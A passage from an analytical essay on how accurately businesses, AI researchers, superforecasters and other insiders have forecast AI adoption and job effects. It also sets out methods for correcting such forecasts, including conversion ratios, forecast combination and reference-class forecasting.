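As with the invented hotels, the national totals can't show how many of the firms that expected to start using AI did so. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of all firms did not use AI but expected to. Even if none of them had started, the national forecast would have been right as long as one in 24 of the other non-users had started using AI.

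Bonney and colleagues come closest to following firms, because they cross-tabulated each firm's current use with its own forecast. About 5.0% of firms used AI. Of those, 14.5% expected to stop and another 17.6% were unsure. This allows a better conversion ratio than the one above, because it gives a true planned share, the 2.8%. Use reached about 5.7% by September 2024, so:

c = (5.7 − 5.0) / 2.8 = 0.25

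The ratio was almost exactly the same for customer service managers who predicted in 2018 how much they would use AI 18 months later. But part of the shortfall comes from firms that stopped using AI. If the 0.7% of firms that planned to stop did so, new users made up 1.4% of all firms, half the share that had planned to start.

The survey could also show how many of the planners were among those new users. The bureau surveys each panel every 12 weeks for a year, so it could compare a firm's forecast with what the same firm reported 24 weeks later. Many firms will have replied only once, and those that reply every time may be better organised than the rest, but even a biased sample would show more than the totals do. Goldschlag's comparison and the six-month comparison by Highfill and Samuels both use totals.

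Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–18, as reported in a 2019 Census survey, with what later happened in their industries. According to TechInformed, productivity grew faster in industries where many firms wanted to expand their range of products. Industries where many wanted to automate labour had no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to output, but they used more capital and bought fewer outside services. The comparison covers whole industries over several years, when much else was changing, and Highfill and Samuels describe the links as murky.

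### Forecasts of staff numbers

Businesses have expected AI to change their headcount more often than it has. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their total employment in the past six months, and 2.8% reported an increase due to AI. Among firms that expected to use AI in the next six months, 6.1% expected it to reduce their employment and 6.5% expected an increase.

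The bureau asked about past effects again two years later. About 96% of AI-using firms reported no change in headcount over six months, and the rest split evenly between cuts and increases, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. So about 2% reported cuts, a third of the share that had expected them in 2024. Forecasts of increases were also about three times too high, so enthusiasm for replacing people is hard to blame for the error. Firms seem to overestimate how often their headcount will change in either direction.

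The comparison has two weaknesses. Firms reported only on a later half-year than the one the forecasts covered. The new wording in 2025 also brought in firms that use AI lightly and have little reason to change their staffing because of it. Even if all of those extra firms reported no change, the share with cuts among the remaining firms would be about 2% × 1.73, or 3.5%, still well below 6.1%.

A more serious objection is that managers may not notice the effect. If a firm hires two graduates instead of four, its manager may truthfully report "no change" because nobody lost a job. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) summarises studies that use payrolls and résumés instead of surveys. In one, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. In another, junior employment at firms recruiting people to introduce generative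 AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mostly through slower hiring. But a third study found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring is much smaller after accounting for remote work, and Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms using AI in more of their functions were more likely to have shrinking employment.

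The forecast job cuts were larger than firms later reported, though they may have been closer to what actually happened to junior jobs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a 0.7% cut over three years, which cannot be checked until about the end of 2028.

### Why six months is easier than ten years

Much of a six-month forecast of AI use reflects current use. Of the firms that expected in the winter of 2023–24 to be using AI in six months, 52% already were. At the end of 2025, firms expected a rise of only about 3 points, which left little room for a large error. A managing partner asked about the next ten years can't rely on current use in the same way.

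The S-curve adds to the advantage of forecasting only six months ahead. AI use under the old survey wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in September 2025, which gives a speed b of about 0.53 a year if the ceiling is 100%. Suppose the true speed from then on is 20% higher than a forecaster assumes. After six months, the forecast is 12.7% and actual use is 13.2%, a difference too small for this kind of survey to detect. After five years, the forecast is 61% and actual use is 73%.

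A firm also knows things about the next six months that it can't know about the next five years, such as whether it has signed a contract or budgeted the money. AI products change less in six months than in five years, so new information is less likely to upset the firm's plans.

Even so, firms quickly become less sure of their own AI use as they look ahead. In the winter of 2023–24, 11% of firms did not know whether they were using AI at the time, and 23% did not know whether they would be using it in six months, the shortest period anyone asked about.

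## How insiders compare with other forecasters

Businesses can usually predict their own AI use six months ahead to within a percentage point or two. But planners often want forecasts for whole sectors and longer periods, and they can get those from other sources. AI researchers know more about the technology, experienced forecasters have more practice with probabilities, and extending a trend line takes almost no effort. Insiders' forecasts deserve extra weight only where they are more accurate than these alternatives.

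A fair comparison is difficult because outsiders have mostly forecast something different. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates what AI can do from its deployment and from the changes in society that follow. Few people have both the technical knowledge to judge what a tool can do and the knowledge of an organisation's budget, customers and legal duties needed to judge how it will adopt the tool. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, was much more accurate about AI's skill with medical images than about radiologists' jobs.

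### AI researchers on truck driving and phone banking

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do a truck driver's job by 2027 and telephone banking within 8.2 years, or by about 2024. Researchers educated in Europe, North America and Asia were within three years of each other on truck driving, but the Asian and North American groups were 44 years apart on when AI would outperform people at every task.

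These dates forecast when AI will be able to do the work, not when employers will use it. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, told respondents to its 2022 questionnaire to "Think feasibility, not adoption" (AI Impacts, 2022). A job counted as automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer had bought one. The bar was lower for single tasks, which counted as feasible if a leading lab could build the system within a year. A date of 2027 for truck driving therefore does not mean that fleets will be running driverless trucks in 2027.

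Both survey respondents and readers seem to have trouble separating what AI can do from whether it is adopted. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The question about occupations told respondents to ignore adoption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest that some may have answered about adoption anyway, and Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as one that requires economic deployment.

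The 2027 forecast for truck driving has a year left. Aurora's trucks have carried freight on Texas highways with nobody on board since July 2026, so the highway part of the job is ahead of the forecast. But the job also includes driving on city streets, loading and dealing with customers. No machine does all of that better and more cheaply than a person, so the forecast will probably turn out too early. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 had already moved the date past 2027, according to the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

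Insiders asked about trucks gave a wider range of dates. The industry leaders McKinsey surveyed in 2021 expected driverless highway service between depots in 2026 or later, close to the researchers' date. Suppliers had promised launches in 2023 and 2024. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an interview study of truck and ride-hailing drivers, reports that many accepted that automation was coming but almost all thought it was at least ten years away. That estimate was too late if a few driverless trucks in Texas count as automation, but it may prove about right for the drivers' own jobs, which is probably what they had in mind.

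Telephone banking is harder to score. The milestone requires AI to serve customers as well as human operators do, including one-off requests such as a replacement card, "without annoying customers more than humans". Alexander's 2023 magazine article grading the surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*, did not count it as achieved. Most service organisations now use AI agents, which can carry out such requests. But most customers still want to be able to reach a person, so a bank's AI might do everything an operator does and still annoy people more. The forecast date of 2024 was probably somewhat early, and either way it would have been little help to a bank deciding how many operators to hire.

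### How well researchers judged the technology

Alexander compared the researchers' dates for 32 milestones with what AI had achieved by 2023. The 2016 group did well, forecasting six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group did badly on the same questions. Nine milestones had arrived, all sooner than the group expected, and it had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT, released a few months after the 2022 survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

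AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the survey. For example, a poker program beat professional players in 2019, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Lawyers and police officers have overlooked AI in their own work tools, and AI researchers evidently overlook some of their field's achievements.

The good result for 2016 depends partly on how Alexander averaged the answers. He lists the 2016 forecast for high-school history essays as 2023, the year he judged that AI managed it. The published paper gives 2026, three years late. For telephone banking, he lists 2022 and the paper gives 2024. He acknowledges that deciding when AI first achieved something is also subjective, so the scores are rough. The 2022 result is too lopsided for these problems to explain it.

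The 2022 researchers were also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predicted order and the actual order. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but in 2023 it still had not beaten the best players. This matters for jobs because forecasting which occupations AI will affect first also requires predicting order.

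People asked about an unfamiliar milestone may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved back by three years, half as fast as time passed. Trucking leaders did worse between 2021 and 2023, when their predicted dates moved back at least as fast as time passed. The wording of the question also affects forecasts. In 2023, half of the researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task, and the other half gave the probability for fixed years. The two versions should agree, but one implied a wait of 17 years and the other 34.

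Researchers may have continued to underestimate AI after ChatGPT. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input within 27 years. By July 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's problems have known answers, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers' dates were too late.

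Even an accurate forecast of what AI can do would be a poor guide to how much people use it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that this would reach 40% in five years. Five years later, 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The survey figures are shares of tasks and the Census figure is a share of firms, and nobody has measured whether the 40% was right. Still, anyone who had read it as a forecast of adoption would have expected far too much of it.

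### Experienced forecasters and futurists

The classic study of expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics professionally to put probabilities on future events, and collected about 82,000 probabilities. Most questions asked whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations, as Grace and colleagues note, and specialists were hardly better than well-informed people from other fields.

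Tetlock's experts mostly forecast events they could not influence. A manager who plans to buy software partly controls whether the forecast comes true, which may be why American businesses' forecasts beat the trend line at the end of 2024. But the customer service managers of 2018 also controlled their purchases, and their AI forecasts were less accurate than a forecast of no change.

Tetlock later studied people with unusually good records on many kinds of questions, whom he called superforecasters. Some of them use Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts on thousands of questions. Alexander cites a comparison of the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The rule estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n tries as (s + 1) / (n + 2). A company that released a new model in three of the last four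 quarters would have a 4/6, or 67%, chance of doing so in the next. Metaculus beat the rule on AI questions, but its lead was about 70% of its lead on all questions (0.88 against 1.25). Most of the AI questions were about things like product releases, so the result does not show that the site can forecast how fast businesses will adopt AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, compared superforecasters with specialists in a 2022 tournament that covered AI progress among other subjects. In 2025 it checked the questions that had come due and found that both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.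 Specialists were also less wrong about AI's results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but over all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Subject knowledge helped with AI forecasts, but not enough. The tournament's questions were mainly about test scores and other technical results. The Institute's ongoing panel of AI experts, which began in 2025, does forecast adoption. Its median member expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Employers could use this kind of forecast, but nobody can check its accuracy for another four years.

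Professional futurists are the outsiders the public hears from most, and the best-known ones have a poor record. In a 2001 essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year. Kurzweil knew that any single technology follows an S-curve, but assumed that a new one would always arrive to continue the growth. Futurists with poor records tend to apply one such idea to every subject, and they seldom find out why their earlier forecasts failed. People with detailed knowledge of an industry have usually done better, which favours insiders, but insiders rarely go back to their old forecasts either. Salesforce had the figures to score its customers' plans but published growth rates instead.

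### Which jobs will shrink

Outsiders have also forecast AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* (2025) compares AI experts' and American adults' views on whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in certain occupations.

| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
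| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |
| All jobs in the US | 39% | 64% |

The experts were less worried than the public about jobs as a whole but more worried about the jobs of truck drivers and lawyers. Among the public, 21% were unsure about truck drivers. One expert told Pew that truck drivers would probably be gone in 10 or 20 years. The expert's view of the technology is reasonable, but it leaves out the parts of the job besides highway driving, which the freight professionals in Tech.co's survey were less likely to overlook.

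Pew's question, like Altman Weil's about Watson, does not specify how many jobs would disappear. Even in the 2040s, scoring the answers will require estimating how many jobs there would have been without AI.

### Judging the tool and judging the organisation

| Forecasters | What the tool can do | How organisations take it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Mixed in 2016, far too slow in 2022 | No scored surveys |
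| Superforecasters | Too slow, by more than specialists | No scored surveys |
| Practitioners | Radiologists foresaw AI as a second reader; lawyers expected too much change in their work | Radiologists met most of their plans, over five years; lawyers' use outran theirs in 2023 |
| Managers and buyers | Hardly ever asked | Far too high for customer service in 2018; close for all businesses since the end of 2024 |
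| Suppliers | Most truck launches later than promised | Little evidence |

AI researchers are the best group to ask about AI's capabilities, since the specialists in the Institute's tournament did better than the superforecasters. But they did not see generative AI coming. In 2022, few American lawyers expected AI to become mainstream in their profession soon. That summer, AI researchers forecast that the abilities that make the tools useful were four to ten years away. The lawyers forecast too little adoption largely because they, like the researchers, underestimated how soon the technology would have these abilities.

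Insiders have done better at predicting job losses. Most radiologists did not expect to lose their jobs, and the losses that Hinton pointed to in radiology and White House economists pointed to in trucking have not happened. But outsiders who studied the work closely also did well, which suggests that knowing how a job works matters more than being employed in it. The sociologist Steve Viscelli was more cautious than the White House about predicting losses in trucking, and Gartner's 2022 forecast of how much call-centre work AI would automate was probably closer to the truth than service professionals' estimate of how much it was already doing.

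These comparisons are not a controlled test, because the groups answered different questions in different years. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters of advanced AI have too few resolved forecasts to check their accuracy, and the shortage is worse for adoption. A proper test would be easy to run. The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. AI researchers and superforecasters could forecast the same national figure on the same day, and all three groups could be scored six months later.

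## How much weight to give an insider forecast

Until someone runs that test, a planner has to judge an insider forecast from past cases, which are enough for a rough procedure. The planner works out exactly what the insider predicted, reduces the stated plan by as much as similar plans have fallen short, and averages the result with a simple baseline. Launch dates need a different correction because they have no planned share to reduce.

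### Step one: identify the insider, the level of adoption and the deadline

Forecasts need the least correction when they concern the near future and the speaker controls the outcome, as when US businesses forecast their own AI use six months ahead. Suppliers' launch dates have needed much more correction. The law firm leaders who could "envision" Watson replacing associates gave no figure to correct, so a planner should leave answers like theirs out of the calculation.

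It is easy to misjudge AI adoption when a manager answers for a whole organisation. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They distinguish an organisation's decision to buy an AI tool from its staff's decision to consult it regularly. One participant from the legal field said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. A managing partner's purchasing plans are therefore a poor guide to how many of the firm's lawyers will use the tool.

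If a forecast has no deadline, the planner should choose one, state it, and use a conversion ratio measured over about the same period. The same plans can look like a poor predictor of adoption after 18 months and a good one after five years, as the European radiologists' plans did.

In the 2024 survey of Michigan local governments, 2% of officials believed that their police used predictive tools, and 17% thought they were likely to in the near future. The officials are at best indirect buyers of these tools, the survey counts any use as adoption, and "the near future" is vague. Eighteen months is a reasonable reading, and the customer service managers surveyed in 2018 were asked about the same period.

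### Step two: correct the stated plan

The correction turns the conversion ratio into a forecast:

expected use = A_0 + c × P

A_0 is current use, P is the planned share and c is a conversion ratio from an earlier case. The customer service managers' ratios were 0.24 for AI and 0.48 for chatbots. For Michigan they give:

2 + 0.24 × 17 ≈ 6%

2 + 0.48 × 17 ≈ 10%

At face value, the officials' answers implied 19%.

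Market researchers have made corrections like this for decades. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a 1989 study by Jamieson and Bass in which 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients regularly measured and used purchase intentions. Forecasters usually adjust the answers based on what people in earlier surveys went on to buy. MarketingProfs, a marketing publisher, cites the BASES model from the research company ACNielsen as a popular example.

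Multiplying by a single ratio assumes that purchases rise linearly with intentions. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found a linear relationship for durable goods such as cars but a nonlinear one for everyday packaged goods. An AI system that a police force budgets for is more like a durable good than a packaged one, so assuming a linear relationship is fair.

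#### Why plans exceed purchases

*Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) gives three reasons why intentions and purchases differ. People's answers are biased, their circumstances change, and some never act on intentions they sincerely hold. These errors do not cancel out across a large sample, because respondents often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones.

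Their model of exaggeration assumes that some respondents give a certain answer whatever they really intend, and that the survey records the higher of that answer and the true one. Suppose 15% of managers really plan to buy some software and 20% would answer "yes, we plan to" in any case, perhaps because their executives expect it. The survey then shows a planned share of:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32%

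If every real planner buys and nobody else does, the conversion ratio is 15 / 32 ≈ 0.47, almost the same as for chatbots. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that organisations tried to adopt a technology and failed.

#### Borrowing a ratio

Nobody has a conversion ratio for predictive policing in Michigan, so the calculation uses one from another sector. According to Armstrong and colleagues, forecasters of new products similarly take rates from similar products or industry norms, and the accuracy of the results depends on how similar the products are.

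The ratios in the sectors covered so far run from slightly below zero, for lawyers in 2019–20, to 1.9, for lawyers in 2023–24, a range too wide to give a useful forecast on its own. Technologies in American policing are closer matches. Crime mapping had a ratio of about 0.3 and predictive software at large forces about 0.55, though the evidence for both is weak. Those ratios would put Michigan at 7% and 11%, close to the customer service results. The body camera ratio of 0.9 would give 17%, but public protest helped cameras to spread, while campaigners in cities such as Los Angeles opposed predictive software.

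A planner should also match the newness of the technology and the length of the forecast. In the 2007 version of their 1997 paper *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. David Alexander (2008; not the Alexander who graded the AI researchers' forecasts) ran three field studies for a dissertation at Duke University. Consumers followed through less often on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and the difference grew with time. A ratio from office software would therefore probably be too high for a technology that buyers have never used.

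Marketing studies also disagree about whether intentions forecast better than extrapolation, which matters for AI surveys. Intentions did better in the study by Armstrong and colleagues but not in the one by Lee, Elango and Schnaars. To find out why, Armstrong's team tried each study's method on the other's data, but the disagreement remained. They suspect that differences in the samples or the questions caused it. In their own data, the same people reported their intentions and later their purchases, while Lee's team compared one group's intentions with sales figures from elsewhere. The question in Lee's data also allowed only "yes", "no" or "maybe".

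Most AI surveys have the same weaknesses as Lee's data: they question different people each time and seldom ask for probabilities. There is therefore reason to expect the correction to help less with AI than it did with cars. But the intentions of American wireless customers still predicted subscriptions better than extrapolation did when Armstrong's team took the subscription figures from other sources, so the method can still work when the sample changes.

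#### People who answer "don't know"

In Michigan, 51% of the officials did not know whether their police used predictive tools or were likely to. The calculation above in effect treats them all as non-users with no plans. Leaving them out raises current use to 4% (2 / 49) and the planned share to 35% (17 / 49), which doubles the forecast.

| Treatment of "don't know" | Use now | Likely | Forecast, c = 0.24 | Forecast, c = 0.48 |
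|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as no use and no plans | 2% | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| Leave out | 4% | 35% | 12% | 21% |

The lower row would be right only if the officials who did not know worked with police forces just like those of the officials who did. Predictive software is rare, and an official is more likely to have heard about a purchase than about the lack of one, so the upper row is probably closer, though it may be somewhat low. In the Census Bureau's survey, firms that could not say whether they used AI were larger on average than firms that did, so some "don't know" answers may come from users.

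Removing the "don't know" option would not solve the problem. Sun and Morwitz describe research showing that some people choose it to avoid the effort of forming an opinion, but that people without a definite answer reply at random when it is missing. It would be better to ask people who know, which in Michigan would mean the police departments.

### Step three: combine the result with a baseline

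A corrected plan and a baseline draw on different information, so their average can be more accurate than either. Bates and Granger (1969) showed this with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to decide its weight. If the errors are unrelated, each forecast should have a weight inversely proportional to its mean squared error, the average of its squared past errors:

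w = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²) = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Here w is the weight on the first forecast, 1 − w is the weight on the second, and s₁² and s₂² are their mean squared errors. If one forecast has half the mean squared error of the other, it gets two-thirds of the weight.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the airline figures for 1953. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, so the formula gives them almost equal weights. A plain average of their forecasts had an error of 150, a fifth lower than the better method's.

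The two customer service forecasts of 2018 allow a small test of a borrowed ratio against a no-change baseline. Applying the chatbot ratio to the AI plans gives 24 + 0.48 × 34 ≈ 40%, 8 points above the actual 32%. Applying the AI ratio to the chatbot plans gives 23 + 0.24 × 31 ≈ 30%, nearly 8 points below the actual 38%. Forecasts of no change were 8 points too low for AI and 15 points too low for chatbots.

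| | Error for AI | Error for chatbots | Mean squared error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan corrected with a borrowed ratio | +8.3 | −7.6 | 63 | 0.70 |
| No change | −8 | −15 | 145 | 0.30 |

For Michigan, a ratio halfway between the two, 0.36, gives a corrected plan of about 8%. The no-change baseline is 2%, so the combined forecast is:

0.70 × 8 + 0.30 × 2 ≈ 6%

The errors should be smaller in Michigan, where the planned share is about half as large, but the same weights can apply because they depend only on the relative size of the errors. If the errors shrink in proportion to the planned share, the combined forecast would typically be off by 3 or 4 points.

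Bates and Granger's formula assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. A no-change baseline is consistently too low when use is rising, as it was for both AI and chatbots. A trend is a better baseline when two or more earlier measurements exist. Michigan has only one, and the national figure of 4% ten years earlier doesn't suggest growth, so a no-change baseline is reasonable there.

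#### When the errors are correlated

Two forecasts that make the same mistakes gain less from averaging. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the first forecast becomes:

w = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

The two methods' errors on the airline forecasts had a correlation of about 0.56. If the errors had been uncorrelated, the average of the two methods would have had a mean squared error of about 96 instead of 150.

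A corrected plan and a no-change baseline are likely to have correlated errors, because both start from the same measurement of current use. If that measurement is too low, both forecasts will be too low. Both would also miss a sudden change such as the arrival of ChatGPT.

In the customer service example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the corrected plan's weight from 0.70 to 0.86 and the Michigan forecast to about 7%. If the correlation is above about 0.66, the formula gives the corrected plan a weight of more than 1 and the baseline a negative weight. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the general rule that both weights stay between zero and one only if the correlation is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger (7.9 / 12 here).

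A planner with little data should usually ignore the correlation, even though the mathematics is sound. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that methods that ignored correlations did better in large tests than methods that used them, because forecasters can rarely estimate correlations well.

### Cooke's classical model

An analyst can also set weights by testing the forecasters. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this at Delft University of Technology and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer the real question along with test questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Volcanologists, for example, have used the method to estimate the risk from an active volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

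For each question an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. The analyst first calculates:

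2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share expected to fall there. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two call-centre managers each answer ten questions about AI use. For one manager, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four bands, which gives a score of 0.83. The other manager is too optimistic, so the true answers fall 4, 4, 2 and 0 times, which gives a score of 0.006.

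The method also gives each expert an information score, which measures how narrow their ranges are compared with a broad background range that is the same for everyone. An expert who says that between 0% and 100% of firms will use AI is well calibrated but gives no useful information. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off. Information scores usually vary much less between experts than calibration scores do, so the optimistic manager would have almost no influence, however narrow their ranges.

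Few insiders in any of the sectors have made enough adoption forecasts with known outcomes for this method to work. Most gave a single percentage or date, without a range. Many surveys also question different people each time, so individual respondents can't build up a record. Aurora, which has one of the longest records, forecast essentially the same event four times.

With only three questions, the scores would mostly reflect luck. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and a perfectly calibrated person has a 27% chance of missing at least one.

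Analysts could also test insiders with questions about the present. For example, they could ask call-centre managers to estimate what share of service organisations reported using chatbots in a survey the managers have not seen. This would show whether the managers know the limits of their knowledge, though someone may judge the present well and the future badly. To test real forecasts, analysts could use the Census Bureau's survey. If insiders forecast a range for their sector's AI use every three months, they would have ten scored forecasts after about three years, although forecasts made so close together would tend to share the same errors.

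### Correcting launch dates with a reference class

A planner can adjust a predicted launch date for how late similar launches have been. The approach goes back to the 1970s, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that forecasters start from the results of similar past cases.

Kahneman often told a story about a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, but had not used this knowledge when making an estimate a few minutes earlier. The team took eight years. Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo later called a forecast built from the details of one project the inside view, and a forecast based on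 similar projects the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, lists how far each overran, and adds an allowance that depends on how much risk the client will accept. In 2004 work for the British Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg suggested adding 40% to the budget of a rail project for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh, the larger allowance raised the estimate from about £255 million to £400 million.

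In 2023, Daimler Truck and its subsidiary Torc promised driverless trucks by 2027. Three other suppliers named a date at least two years ahead for commercial driverless service. Aurora launched 1.3 years late, or 2.6 if trucks with observers on board don't count, and TuSimple and Embark never launched. On that record, the Daimler trucks have a one in three chance of entering service, and if they do, it would be between spring 2029 and the middle of 2030.

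This estimate is too pessimistic, because the reference class is tiny and Daimler differs from the companies in it. Flyvbjerg could draw on dozens of railways, but there have not been that many driverless truck launches. TuSimple and Embark were young companies that depended on investors, while Daimler earns money from building trucks and can pay for a delay. The 2029 to 2030 range is more useful than the one in three chance, since the technical causes of delay apply to every company.

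Volvo's plan to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027 should be compared with other forecasts made less than a year ahead. There are three, two by Aurora and one by Kodiak. If only service with nobody on board counts as driverless, they slipped by 1.2 years, 0.1 years and at least 1.9 years. Adding the median slip would move Volvo's launch to the middle of 2028. But Aurora's 1.2-year slip happened because a truck maker asked for observers in its cabs, and Volvo makes its own trucks, so there is good reason to add less than the median.

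Unfinished projects should stay in the class with their minimum slip, as Kodiak does here. The median is safer than the average because it can be calculated even if some projects never launch, as long as more than half do.

### Objections

**Generative AI may have made old ratios useless.** The 2018 customer service ratios would have badly underestimated the use of AI agents. Applied to the 2025 plans, they give 47% and 55%, but use had already reached 66% after ten months. Roman and Bertolotti cite a study of one American university where AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks for new technology by a factor of 2.34.

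But the shift after 2022 was not immediate, and US businesses' plans from the winter of 2023–24 still had a ratio of only about 0.25. It is best to use recent ratios for generative AI and older ratios for older kinds of software, which in Michigan include most predictive tools.

Forecasters who publish regularly can also use their latest error to adjust their next forecast. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the errors in the airline forecasts persisted from month to month. Moving each combined forecast by half of the previous error cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103. They found that a correction of about half was also a good starting point for professional forecasts of the US economy.

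The Census Bureau's figures show both the benefit and the limit of this correction. Businesses' September 2023 forecast was about 1.2 points too high. Subtracting half of that error from their April 2024 forecast would have lowered it from 6.8% to 6.2%. Actual use was about 5.7%, so the correction would have halved the error. At the end of 2024, the same method would have lowered a forecast that was already about right, because a correction based on the last error always responds to a turning point one forecast late.

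Insiders often know about obstacles that no baseline contains. In 2026 Paccar's chief executive had no plans to take drivers out of the company's trucks, which a trend line through Aurora's mileage could not have shown. Lawyers likewise knew how their firms charged for junior associates' work.

That is a reason to combine the insider forecast with the baseline instead of discarding it. It is a weaker reason to trust the insider alone, because a stated plan often leaves out obstacles that colleagues know about. For instance, customer service managers were less worried about the state of their data than the operations staff who looked after it were.

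Obstacles also change, and participants in all four fields of Yu and colleagues' study said that people warmed to AI tools as they used them more. *Human judgment*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, warns that adjusting a statistical forecast by hand can make it worse as well as better. A sensible rule is to adjust the combined forecast only for a specific fact that the past data could not reflect, such as a cancelled contract or a new law, and to write down the reason so that someone can check it later.

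Published forecasts change behaviour. A manager who reads that most competitors plan to buy AI may buy it too. Asking people about their plans can also change what they do. Sun and Morwitz cite studies in which consumers who had answered questions about their purchase intentions later bought more than similar consumers who had not.

A forecast can also affect the labour market. If medical students had followed Hinton's advice, the number of radiologists would have fallen even without AI replacing any of them, and his forecast would have seemed correct.

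In customer service, any effect of publishing insiders' plans was too small to close the gap between plans and use. If Salesforce's 2018 report encouraged some managers to buy AI, the ratio would have been lower than 0.24 without it. Past ratios already include the effect of publication, so they remain usable as long as insiders' plans keep reaching the public in the same way. The problem is worse for a planner who can change the outcome, such as a state official who reads a low forecast for police software and decides to pay for it. That official needs a forecast for each possible decision, and the Michigan calculation covers only the case in which nobody steps in.

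A handful of cases is not enough to determine a weight. In the customer service example, the corrected plan would get a weight of 0.48 based on the AI case alone, but 0.80 based on the chatbot case alone.

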